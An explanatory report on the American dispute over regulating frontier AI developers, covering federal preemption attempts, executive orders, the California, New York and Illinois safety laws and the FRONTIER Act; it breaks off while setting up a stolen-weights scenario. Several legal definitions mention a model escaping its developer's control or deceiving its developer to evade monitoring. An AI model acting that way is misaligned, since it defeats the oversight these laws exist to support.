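# Existing law or new safety duties: the American dispute over regulating frontier AI developers

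## The dispute, and how federal and state AI policy in the United States came apart

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The main American laws and bills define a frontier developer as a company that trains a model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, a scale that only very well-funded companies reach. Most of these laws and bills reserve their heavier duties for large frontier developers, which also pass a size threshold, usually $500 million in annual revenue. Americans disagree about whether these companies should be subject only to the laws that already apply to everyone or also to duties written specifically for them.

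Since 2025, the federal government and many states have moved in opposite directions on regulating frontier AI developers. On his first day back in office, President Donald Trump revoked the federal order that required developers to share their safety tests, and his administration has since tried to stop states from writing their own safety duties. State legislatures, including some controlled by Republicans, have continued to write them. In November 2026, Democrats won both houses of the Congress that sits from January 2027.

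### Terms of the dispute

In this debate, "existing law" means general laws that cover AI without naming it, including tort law (such as negligence), consumer protection, computer crime, civil rights, and the rules of particular industries. On October 14, 2026, for example, the attorneys general of eight states filed coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI under their statutes on unfair and deceptive trade practices, the same kind of statute that applies to used-car dealers. According to Zweifel-Keegan's *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, the complaints allege that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe while it sped up its safety testing. AI-specific rules are written for AI, such as Connecticut's new requirement that employers who use AI in employment matters tell job applicants that they are dealing with an AI system.

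Use-based AI rules govern what someone does with AI. Colorado's law of May 2026, for example, requires companies that deploy AI in areas such as hiring, housing, education or banking to tell people when it influences a decision about them. Model-based rules govern how a model is built and released, whoever later uses it. Utah's HB 286, a bill that failed in 2026, would have made the largest developers publish a safety plan. A bank that screens loan applicants with a small off-the-shelf model would fall under Colorado's law but not Utah's bill. The reverse would be true of a laboratory that trained an enormous model and kept it in its own data center. Existing law is mostly use-based. Fraud, for example, is illegal whatever tool the fraudster uses.

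A legislature can also choose between imposing duties that apply before any harm occurs and letting people sue afterward. The FRONTIER Act, the main federal bill, takes the first approach, requiring independent audits, continuing safety assessments and incident reports. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists two bills that take the second, the AI Agent Accountability Act of Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy and Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act. Both would make the operators and developers of AI agents (programs that act on a user's behalf) liable for hacking incidents. Liability lets a company choose its own precautions, but someone must first suffer harm, then trace it and prove it. Both liability bills are specific to AI, so a person can consistently favor new AI law and oppose new rules about how developers do their work.

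Preemption occurs when federal law displaces state law. A federal ceiling bars states from going further than Congress, while a federal floor displaces only weaker state rules. If Congress gave developers 30 days to report a safety incident, a ceiling would displace a 15-day deadline like the one Utah's bill would have set. A floor would allow that deadline but displace a 60-day one. Both designs circulated in Washington in 2026. The Great American AI Act, a House discussion draft, contained a three-year freeze on state AI laws, whereas Trahan's November outline of a revised FRONTIER Act calls for "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Preemption provisions often include a savings clause, which lists the state laws that the federal statute leaves in force, commonly including laws that protect minors.

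Three positions have formed around these choices. Technology companies, trade groups and the Trump administration want government to rely mainly on existing law and to add rules only where that law fails. Others want binding safety duties on the few companies that build the most capable models. A third group, which now includes leading laboratories, wants one narrow federal statute.

### The 2023 order and its repeal

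President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on October 30, 2023. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that lets a president direct private industry for national defense. The order's central duty for developers was disclosure. Developers of AI systems that posed risks to national security, the economy, or public health and safety had to share their safety test results with the government before releasing those systems, according to *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI* (2025). The order also directed agencies to set standards for that testing and, according to The Conference Board, a business research group, included provisions to protect workers and consumers.

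Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, along with many other Biden actions (*President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO*, 2025). The Conference Board attributes the repeal to concerns that the order stifled innovation. Trump could revoke it without Congress because it was an executive order and no legislation backed it.

The federal approach since then has been mostly voluntary. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service report, describes an order of June 2, 2026, in which Trump invited developers to let the government examine new models with strong cyber capabilities for 30 days before wider release. The Service notes a weakness in this approach, which is that a major developer can decline. It also sees the government's concern shifting from AI safety in the 2023 order to security against threats such as cyberattacks in the 2026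 one.

Federal inaction left the states room to act. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls data privacy the nearest precedent. For years, states wrote privacy laws because there was no federal one, while members of Congress, especially Republicans, pressed for a federal law to override the patchwork but could not agree on one.

### Two defeats in Congress

To avoid a repeat, Republicans in Congress put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's 2025 tax and spending bill. The consumer group Public Citizen calculated that it would have blocked at least 200 state laws, including bans on deepfakes and rules for self-driving cars (Bloomberg Government, *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption*, 2025). The Senate turned the ban into a funding condition, under which states that regulated AI would lose access to a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure,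 according to Insurance Journal (2025).

The Senate struck the provision on July 1, 2025, by 99 votes to 1. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, offered the amendment with Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the commerce committee, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep the ban. Axios (2025) reports that Blackburn had earlier agreed on a weaker version with Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, and then abandoned the deal. That probably explains why accounts of the vote disagree about the ban's length. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* describes a ten-year ban, while The Markup (2025) describes one that senators had already cut to five years.

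The tally makes the Senate look more united than it was. Some Republicans objected because they valued their own states' AI laws, others because the pause put popular internet grants at risk. PBS reported that a majority of Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, had written to Congress against the moratorium, as had parents whose children died after online harms. Once the compromise collapsed, senators had little reason to keep supporting the provision. The ban they rejected would also have blocked state rules without putting a federal rule in their place. Cantwell herself said that the vote would let Congress work on "a new federal framework".

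The second attempt came in November 2025, when Trump urged Congress to put a single federal standard into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, or to pass it separately. According to the law firm Fisher Phillips, David Sacks, then the White House's lead AI official, ran the late push for it with support from major AI developers. The defense bill was a sensible choice. Kraus (2026) observes in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through the defense bill, because Congress passes one every year.

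The rider failed again, with opposition from both parties. More than 290 state lawmakers wrote to Congress to oppose it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Reason's *Leaving AI Regulation to the States Could Strangle AI*, an article that favors preemption, names three House Republicans who opposed the rider as federal overreach: Marjorie Taylor Greene, Thomas Massie and Chip Roy. On December 2 the House majority leader, Steve Scalise, told reporters that the defense bill "wasn't the best place" for it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Drive to Block State AI Laws Hits Wall in Congress* (2025). Two days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Scalise* (2025) reported that the text of the proposed moratorium was still unclear.

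### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025, nine days after Scalise spoke. In the order, published in the Federal Register as *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he argued that state-by-state regulation creates 50 different regimes, which start-ups find hardest to follow. He also argued that some states push developers to build ideological bias into their models and that some regulate conduct beyond their own borders. He named one law as an example, Colorado's 2024 act against algorithmic discrimination. The order gave federal agencies a set of tasks, most with deadlines, but did not itself void any state law. The agencies' record over the following year is uneven.

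The Justice Department had 30 days to form an AI Litigation Task Force whose "sole responsibility" would be to challenge state AI laws, for instance by arguing that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. Attorney General Pam Bondi announced the Task Force on January 9, 2026. On April 9, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over Colorado's 2024 act. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, possibly the Task Force's first visible action. The department argued that the act violates the Equal Protection Clause because it requires companies to prevent unintended disparities between groups while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

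Proskauer, a law firm that advises employers, said this was apparently the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, is more cautious about connecting the suit to the order. It notes that the department's announcement did not mention the Task Force, and that its complaint did not raise the act's effects on other states, the theory Trump had put first in his instructions. That ambiguity may be why the Associated Press still reported in June, in a story Fox 32 Chicago ran as *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, that the White House had given no indication of carrying out its threat to go to court.

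In August the department took xAI's side a second time, against Minnesota's ban on AI "nudification" technology, which makes fake nude images of people. It filed a statement of interest, a brief that lets the federal government give its view in other people's lawsuits. This account comes from *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026), published by the left-leaning news site Raw Story. The filing seems inconsistent with the White House's assurance that it would not target state laws that protect consumers and children. Trump's order exempts child-safety laws only in the section on what his advisers may recommend to Congress, not in the section on the Task Force.

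In a memorandum of October 13, Todd Blanche, Bondi's successor, folded the Task Force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new group focuses mainly on the misuse of AI by foreign states, criminal organizations and fraudsters. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* quotes the memorandum as also giving it the department's "affirmative civil litigation" on the subject, so suits against states remain possible, though they would now be one of many responsibilities.

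The Commerce Department has been slower. It had until March 11, 2026 to publish a list of "onerous" state laws, but Jenner & Block's lawyers found no public list in late April. In May, an analysis in the National Law Review described the department's evaluation of state laws as stalled. Other parts of the order depend on that list. The Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on a national disclosure standard for AI models within 90 days of the list's publication, so that period does not begin until the list is published.

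The threat to broadband money depends on it as well. The Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, or BEAD, has a budget of $42.45 billion, and about $21 billion of that remains after the states planned their construction projects. Trump ordered that states with listed laws lose their share of the "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks, as far as federal law allows. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which runs the program, put off its guidance in March, as Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026) reported. In September it released rules for one more round of construction and left the rest for later. The later guidance will have to name the states that lose money over AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Some Remaining BEAD Funds to be Used on New Bidding Round*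 (2026). A spokesperson said it would come once the agency had a better idea of the money being spent, which Broadband Breakfast's *FBA, Benton Pleased By New BEAD Round, Electric Co-ops Want 'Course Correction'* (2026) took to mean many months. Six senators, including members of both parties and one independent, were still pressing for an answer at the end of September, as Keith (2026) reported in *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds*. Governors therefore don't know which laws would be penalized or how much money their states could lose.

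Trump had asked the Federal Trade Commission to explain when the federal ban on deceptive practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter truthful outputs. On July 1 the commissioners voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement, which the commission has not finalized. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's would be "impliedly preempted" to the extent that it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, replied that the commission has no such power. On March 20 the White House published the legislative framework that the order called for, but Congress has not enacted it. As of late November no court had ruled on any of these federal theories.

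### What the states did in the meantime

States enacted 145 AI-related laws in 2025, over 50 percent more than in 2024, according to a count by the tracking firm MultiState cited by S&P Global. The National Conference of State Legislatures counted about 100 enacted measures in 38 states as of July 2025. Trackers define AI laws differently, so the trend is more reliable than any single total. Trump's order did not reverse that trend. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit whose members include companies and academics, told the Associated Press that legislators, including Republicans, introduced more bills in 2026 than in 2025.

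After governors objected that earlier bills to hold developers accountable for bias were too burdensome, state lawmakers proposed narrower measures on chatbots, hiring, and catastrophic accidents. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, and Oregon all passed chatbot laws in 2026. The main change for frontier developers was Illinois's SB 315, which passed almost unanimously and added an independent audit to the kind of safety protocols that California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already required.

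In Utah the administration got what it wanted by sending a letter. HB 286, by the Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, a former sales manager at Google, applied to developers above the 10^26 threshold. The bill's text, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), defines catastrophic risk similarly to the other main American texts. It means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do so by helping to create or release a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or by escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition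 excludes information that a model gives out if people could find substantially the same information elsewhere.

The bill's duties were fairly light. It would have required developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue to publish a safety plan, plus a child protection plan for any chatbot that had a million monthly users and was likely to attract minors. Developers would have had to report safety incidents to a state office within 15 days, and employees who raised safety concerns would have gained protection against retaliation and a right to sue. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (Broadband Breakfast, 2026) reports that the bill had the unanimous backing of a House committee but died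 in the Senate.

The letter's timing and the bill's earlier support make the letter the most likely cause of the bill's failure, though it is hard to prove that it was the only one. Something similar happened in Florida, where the House refused to advance Governor Ron DeSantis's AI "Bill of Rights". Its speaker, Daniel Perez, said that Trump had made clear that AI was a federal matter, and DeSantis answered that the federal government was not acting. Fiefia's career did not suffer, and in June he unseated a Republican state senator, Dan McCay, in a primary, by 69.5 percent to 30.5. The same month he joined 203 state lawmakers from 42 states in a letter opposing the three-year freeze in the Great American AI Act. They argued that the industry would use such a provision in court to attack state laws.

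Colorado's retreat is harder to attribute to federal pressure. The 2024 act, SB24-205, was due to take effect on June 30, 2026. It placed disclosure, reporting and prevention duties on both developers and deployers of systems used for decisions such as mortgage lending, student admissions and hiring. On May 14, before any ruling in the suits by xAI and the Justice Department, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. The replacement requires companies that use AI in important decisions to give notice, but the Electronic Privacy Information Center complains that it removes "many important safety and testing requirements". The AI Law Wiki (2026), a thin source, lists the new law as SB 26-189, starting in January 2027. The federal intervention surely added pressure, but Proskauer's lawyers described efforts to amend and delay the act that were already under way, and the Associated Press attributed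 the weakening to Polis, a Democrat who had pushed for it.

Connecticut moved the other way that spring with SB 5. The law bars companion chatbots, which keep up an ongoing relationship with a person, from interacting with anyone under 18 unless their makers have programmed them not to encourage self-destructive behavior and have given parents tools to manage the child's use. Besides the notice for job applicants, it also requires AI developers to embed data in digital content so that users can tell whether AI created or altered it. Washington and Utah adopted the same requirement in 2026, so Utah's legislature, which dropped HB 286, was still willing to write AI-specific law.

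State officials also began asking for federal rules, but on terms opposite to Trump's. On September 24, a bipartisan group of 26 attorneys general urged Congress to regulate AI development, as the Minnesota Attorney General's Office announced in *Attorney General Ellison calls on Congress to protect Americans* (2026). They want mandatory safety testing, uniform incident reports with public findings, and safety leadership independent of commercial incentives. They also want Congress to leave state AI laws alone, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026), and to let state officials enforce the federal rules alongside their own.

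### Money and votes in 2026

Both camps put money into the midterm campaign. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (political committees that can raise and spend without limit), opened in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments by its own account. It favors a national framework over separate state rules, and its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. On the safety side, Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The group's founders are two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson, who is also president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, and the Republican Chris Stewart. Industry started with far more money, but these opening commitments do not measure what either side had spent by November.

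Some of the state legislators best known for writing AI bills won anyway. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws as a state senator, will enter the House in January, and Fiefia will move up to the Utah Senate. Neither result is strong evidence of how voters in general see frontier regulation, and the national evidence is unclear too. Crowell & Moring reports that 56 percent of voters in one exit poll called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined two subjects. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures that restrict data centers, but someone who worries about the local electricity bill may have no opinion on safety audits.

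*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of December 1, Democrats had won a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. They flipped six governorships for a total of 30, their first majority of governors since 2011, and took full control of six more state governments. They also won the attorney general's office in Georgia, Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Texas, which increases the number of Democratic officials who can bring suits like those against OpenAI.

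The incoming leaders have promised investigations more readily than legislation. Senator Ed Markey of Massachusetts posted on election night that Democrats would need "to plant new forests" for their subpoenas. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, declined in October to rule out a select committee on AI. Some incoming committee chairs have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdictions. In the Senate, Democrats reelected Chuck Schumer as leader on December 1 over Chris Van Hollen, who had backed a joint committee on AI. Schumer has not said whether he supports one.

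Individual members of Congress have gone further. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would ban the release of superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to guard against its risks. Representative Ted Lieu plans to push for requiring companies to keep the technical ability to shut down their systems. More than two dozen House members of both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which intends to help write bills and to brief Congress when AI systems malfunction.

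Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, the most developed of these proposals, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. According to Politico, as summarized by Lau and colleagues, she is now reworking it to preempt only less stringent state laws, widen incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte has not agreed to the changes, and she may go ahead without him. The new House could pass such a bill on Democratic votes alone. Ending a filibuster in the Senate takes 60 votes, so the bill would need at least four Republicans there. It would then need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

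## What the state frontier laws and the main federal bill require

The FRONTIER Act would displace parts of three state laws that grew out of SB 1047, a California bill by state senator Scott Wiener. The legislature passed the bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm, keep the ability to shut a model down completely, hire outside auditors, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

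On September 29, 2025, Newsom signed Wiener's second attempt, SB 53. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, calls SB 1047 "a stricter version" of SB 53. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act* notes that SB 53 omits the "kill switch" and third-party audits included in earlier proposals. SB 53 also drops the duty of reasonable care and the bar on risky releases. It keeps disclosure, incident reporting and protection for employees who raise concerns.

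New York's RAISE Act shrank in a similar way. According to MultiState's *New York’s AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, the version legislators passed in June 2025 barred developers from releasing a model they had determined would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". That term meant 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York’s AI safety and transparency bill* reports that fines could have reached $10 million for a first offense and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after negotiating amendments, which she signed on March 27, 2026. The amended text has no ban on release, and its main fines are capped at $1 million and $3 million. Legislators also removed an audit requirement and borrowed much of California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations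 (RAISE Act)* (2026).

Illinois restored the audit requirement. Its SB 315 otherwise closely follows the California and New York laws, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues report in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

### Who the state laws cover

All three laws apply the 10^26-operation threshold to general-purpose models and count operations used in later fine-tuning (further training that adapts an existing model). A developer therefore can't stay under the threshold by splitting its training into stages. A small company that fine-tunes someone else's very large model could worry that the original training counts toward its own total. New York's definition mostly resolves this concern because it depends on how much computing power the company itself used or intends to use.

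The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) shows that California includes affiliates' revenue in its $500 million test, so a small laboratory inside a large corporation counts as large. New York and Illinois do the same. According to the chart, the New York act applies only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York, whereas SB 53 has no explicit territorial limit. The New York limit probably excludes few commercial models, since most are available online there. The New York act also exempts academic research at accredited New York colleges.

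### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer must write a frontier AI framework, publish it on its website and follow it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists ten subjects the framework must describe in detail. They include the thresholds the developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, its use of outside evaluators, and its protection of unreleased model weights. The weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. The framework must also cover risks from the developer's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and the reasons for the change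 within 30 days.

The other public document is a transparency report, due when a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A small frontier developer's report needs only a way to contact the company, the release date, the supported languages, the types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. New York and Illinois accept a system card, the technical document that laboratories tend to publish with a new model, if it contains the required information.

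New York and Illinois require large developers to send a state office a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models every three months, unless the developer and the office agree on another schedule. The summaries matter because a company may use its most capable model internally for months before the public hears of it. Both states exempt the summaries from public records requests. Developers may also black out trade secrets and security details in the documents they publish, if they explain the redactions and keep the originals for five years.

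The laws also prohibit false statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. Apart from the fines, this may be the laws' strongest provision, because it lets a state sue over safety claims that companies used to make voluntarily.

### Audits in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) takes effect in stages. From January 1, 2027, large developers must pay a fee and file a disclosure statement that names their owners and contacts. The duties to publish a framework and hire an auditor begin on January 1, 2028.

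The auditor checks whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on frameworks and transparency, which includes the duty to follow its own framework. The auditor must have experience with technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie payment to the result. The auditor can see unredacted documents, but the developer may require on-site review and forbid copying. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

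Unlike Illinois, California does not require frontier developers to hire an assessor, but its legislators have worked on rules for assessors. SB 813, as Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in 2025, would have had the attorney general designate private organizations to certify AI developers. Certification would have given a developer a defense in injury lawsuits. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 centered on a state registry of AI auditors.

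### Incidents, whistleblowers and fines

California, New York and Illinois require every frontier developer, large or small, to report a "critical safety incident". California gives developers 15 days from discovery to report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the code text published by Counsel Stack, a legal database. New York and Illinois allow 72 hours from when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In New York the report goes to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers. In Illinois it goes to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours in all three states.

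The term covers four events: theft of or tampering with model weights, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass, loss of control of a model, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring in a way that shows materially greater catastrophic risk. Theft, tampering and loss of control count only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. This condition appears in the New York and Illinois texts and in a California Assembly committee analysis of SB 53. These laws would therefore not require a developer to tell any state that its model had been stolen until someone was hurt.

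SB 53 protects whistleblowers, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* explains, but the amended RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. The version of Illinois's SB 315 engrossed before final passage bars a frontier developer from silencing or punishing an employee who has reasonable cause to report a violation, or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer on another team who noticed a problem would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. It also requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

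California fines developers up to $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50, and the state attorney general enforces the law, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). New York and Illinois, where the attorney general is also the enforcer, set a maximum of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Neither New York nor Illinois lets private citizens sue under its act. Their main penalty clauses apply only to large frontier developers, so a small developer that fails to report an incident breaks the law but doesn't face these fines.

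New York's office may write regulations and consider additional reporting requirements, so the state could tighten the act without a new statute. New York and Illinois can also accept compliance with a federal rule in place of compliance with their own rules. New York can do this only for incident reporting, and Illinois only if the federal rule requires independent audits at least substantially equivalent to those Illinois requires.

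### The FRONTIER Act's size tiers and annual audits

The main federal bill is the *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the detailed rules, receive reports and license the outside assessors. The bill keeps the 10^26 threshold and most of the states' definition of catastrophic risk, but adds help with cyber weapons to the list of dangers.

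The federal bill's size tiers depend on both revenue and AI development spending over the previous 36 months, including those of affiliates. A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Each tier carries the duties of the tiers below it. The spending test covers a laboratory that relies on investors' money and has little revenue, which a $500 million revenue test would not cover. The Under Secretary may raise these thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If more efficient training methods made a dangerous model possible with fewer than 10^26 operations, only Congress could bring its developer under the act.

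Many of the federal bill's duties for large developers resemble those in the state laws. Large developers must publish and follow a framework, send summaries of internal-use risk every three months, register with the Under Secretary and hire an auditor every year. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with its own framework, under independence rules almost identical to those in Illinois. Frameworks and audits are due one year after enactment, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later.

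The bill requires all frontier developers to publish a report with each new or substantially modified model. If a customer receives the model under confidentiality obligations for security reasons, the developer need not publish the report but must send it to the Under Secretary. The bill has no whistleblower section.

The federal bill requires developers to report incidents to the Under Secretary within 72 hours, and to law enforcement within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Unlike the state laws, it requires them to report unauthorized access to model weights or loss of control of a model even if there are no casualties. Developers that break the bill's disclosure or reporting rules face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. These penalties apply to developers of every size, unlike those in New York and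 Illinois. State attorneys general can opt in to receive the incident reports and bring their own cases, but a federal case on the same violations puts theirs on hold.

### Independent verification organizations

Very large developers must also retain an independent verification organization, a private body that the Under Secretary has licensed, to judge whether their framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the size and probability of both.

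To get a license, an applicant must submit its methods and show that it is independent of the AI industry. Once at work, the organization has access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records. At least every six months, it must send the developer and the Under Secretary, at the same time, a report of any weaknesses it found and the corrections it recommends. The developer has 14 days to describe in writing what it has done or intends to do about them. The organization then has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough. The public gets a redacted copy of the report.

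If new information undermines an earlier favorable finding, the organization must file a supplemental report within seven days. If it concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment, for instance after a critical safety incident.

The organization can lose its license if a model it verified has inadequate safeguards, unless it shows that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections that the developer failed to carry out. Lawsuits over a catastrophe are a much smaller threat, because the bill gives the organization immunity except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct, which a plaintiff must prove by clear and convincing evidence. The risk of losing its license would therefore be its main reason not to be lenient.

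Very large developers' duty to hire a licensed organization starts one year after the Under Secretary first licenses one with the capacity to take on a developer. The bill also requires yearly reports to Congress on whether enough of these organizations exist. If none qualified, very large developers would have only the same audit and disclosure duties as large ones.

### The emergency order

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has two steps:

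1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary determination. The developer gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too close to allow it. The order lasts up to 45 days.
2. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding with its factual basis and issue a final order while the provisional one is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a fresh finding.

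A developer has 10 days after a provisional order to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The Secretary must show adequate evidence at the hearing but may appoint the officer who conducts it. Courts can't review a provisional order until there is a final order, except on constitutional claims, so a company could have to keep a model offline for up to 45 days before a judge looked at the evidence. The federal district court in Washington, D.C., can set aside a final order if it is arbitrary or otherwise unlawful.

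An order also binds successors and affiliates, and by default it covers later versions of the model and new models trained substantially on its outputs. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10 million per day, and willful violators could face up to 10 years in prison. No other federal official, including the president, could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except under this section of the bill.

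### The June draft and the November rewrite

Like the Great American AI Act, the June House discussion draft, the FRONTIER Act aims to override state law, but it leaves out the draft's three-year freeze. Section 9 instead bars states from imposing new obligations on developers in disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the section's targets.

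Besides changing preemption and incident reporting, Representative Lori Trahan's November 19 rewrite would add duties covering AI systems that help build their successors. The July bill covers such systems only indirectly, through its rules on risks from internal use. Under that bill, a developer that used one model to design the next would have to report a catastrophic risk it had assessed, but would have no separate duty to disclose how much of the work the model had done.

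| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 1, 2026 | In force from January 1, 2027 | In force from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | Bill |
| Test for heavier duties | Over $500 million revenue | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over $500 million revenue in the previous year | Over 36 months: over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending (large); over $5 billion and at least $10 billion (very large) |
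| Public documents | Framework, model reports | Framework, model reports | Framework, model reports, redacted audit | Framework, model reports, redacted audit; redacted assessments for the very large |
| Outside check | None required | None required | Annual compliance audit | Annual compliance audit; adequacy assessment at least every six months for the very large |
| Incident report | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
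| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security |
| Stolen weights, nobody hurt | No report due | No report due | No report due | Report due |
| Whistleblower section | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Main fines | Up to $1 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Up to $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
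| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general | State attorney general | U.S. attorney general and state attorneys general who opt in |

### A stolen model

Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue has trained a model using 3 x 10^26 operations, three times the threshold. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its security team confirms that an intruder has copied the weights. All three state laws will have taken effect by then. Suppose also that Congress has passed the FRONTIER Act in its July form, that its reporting system is running, and that the state laws somehow remain in force alongside it.

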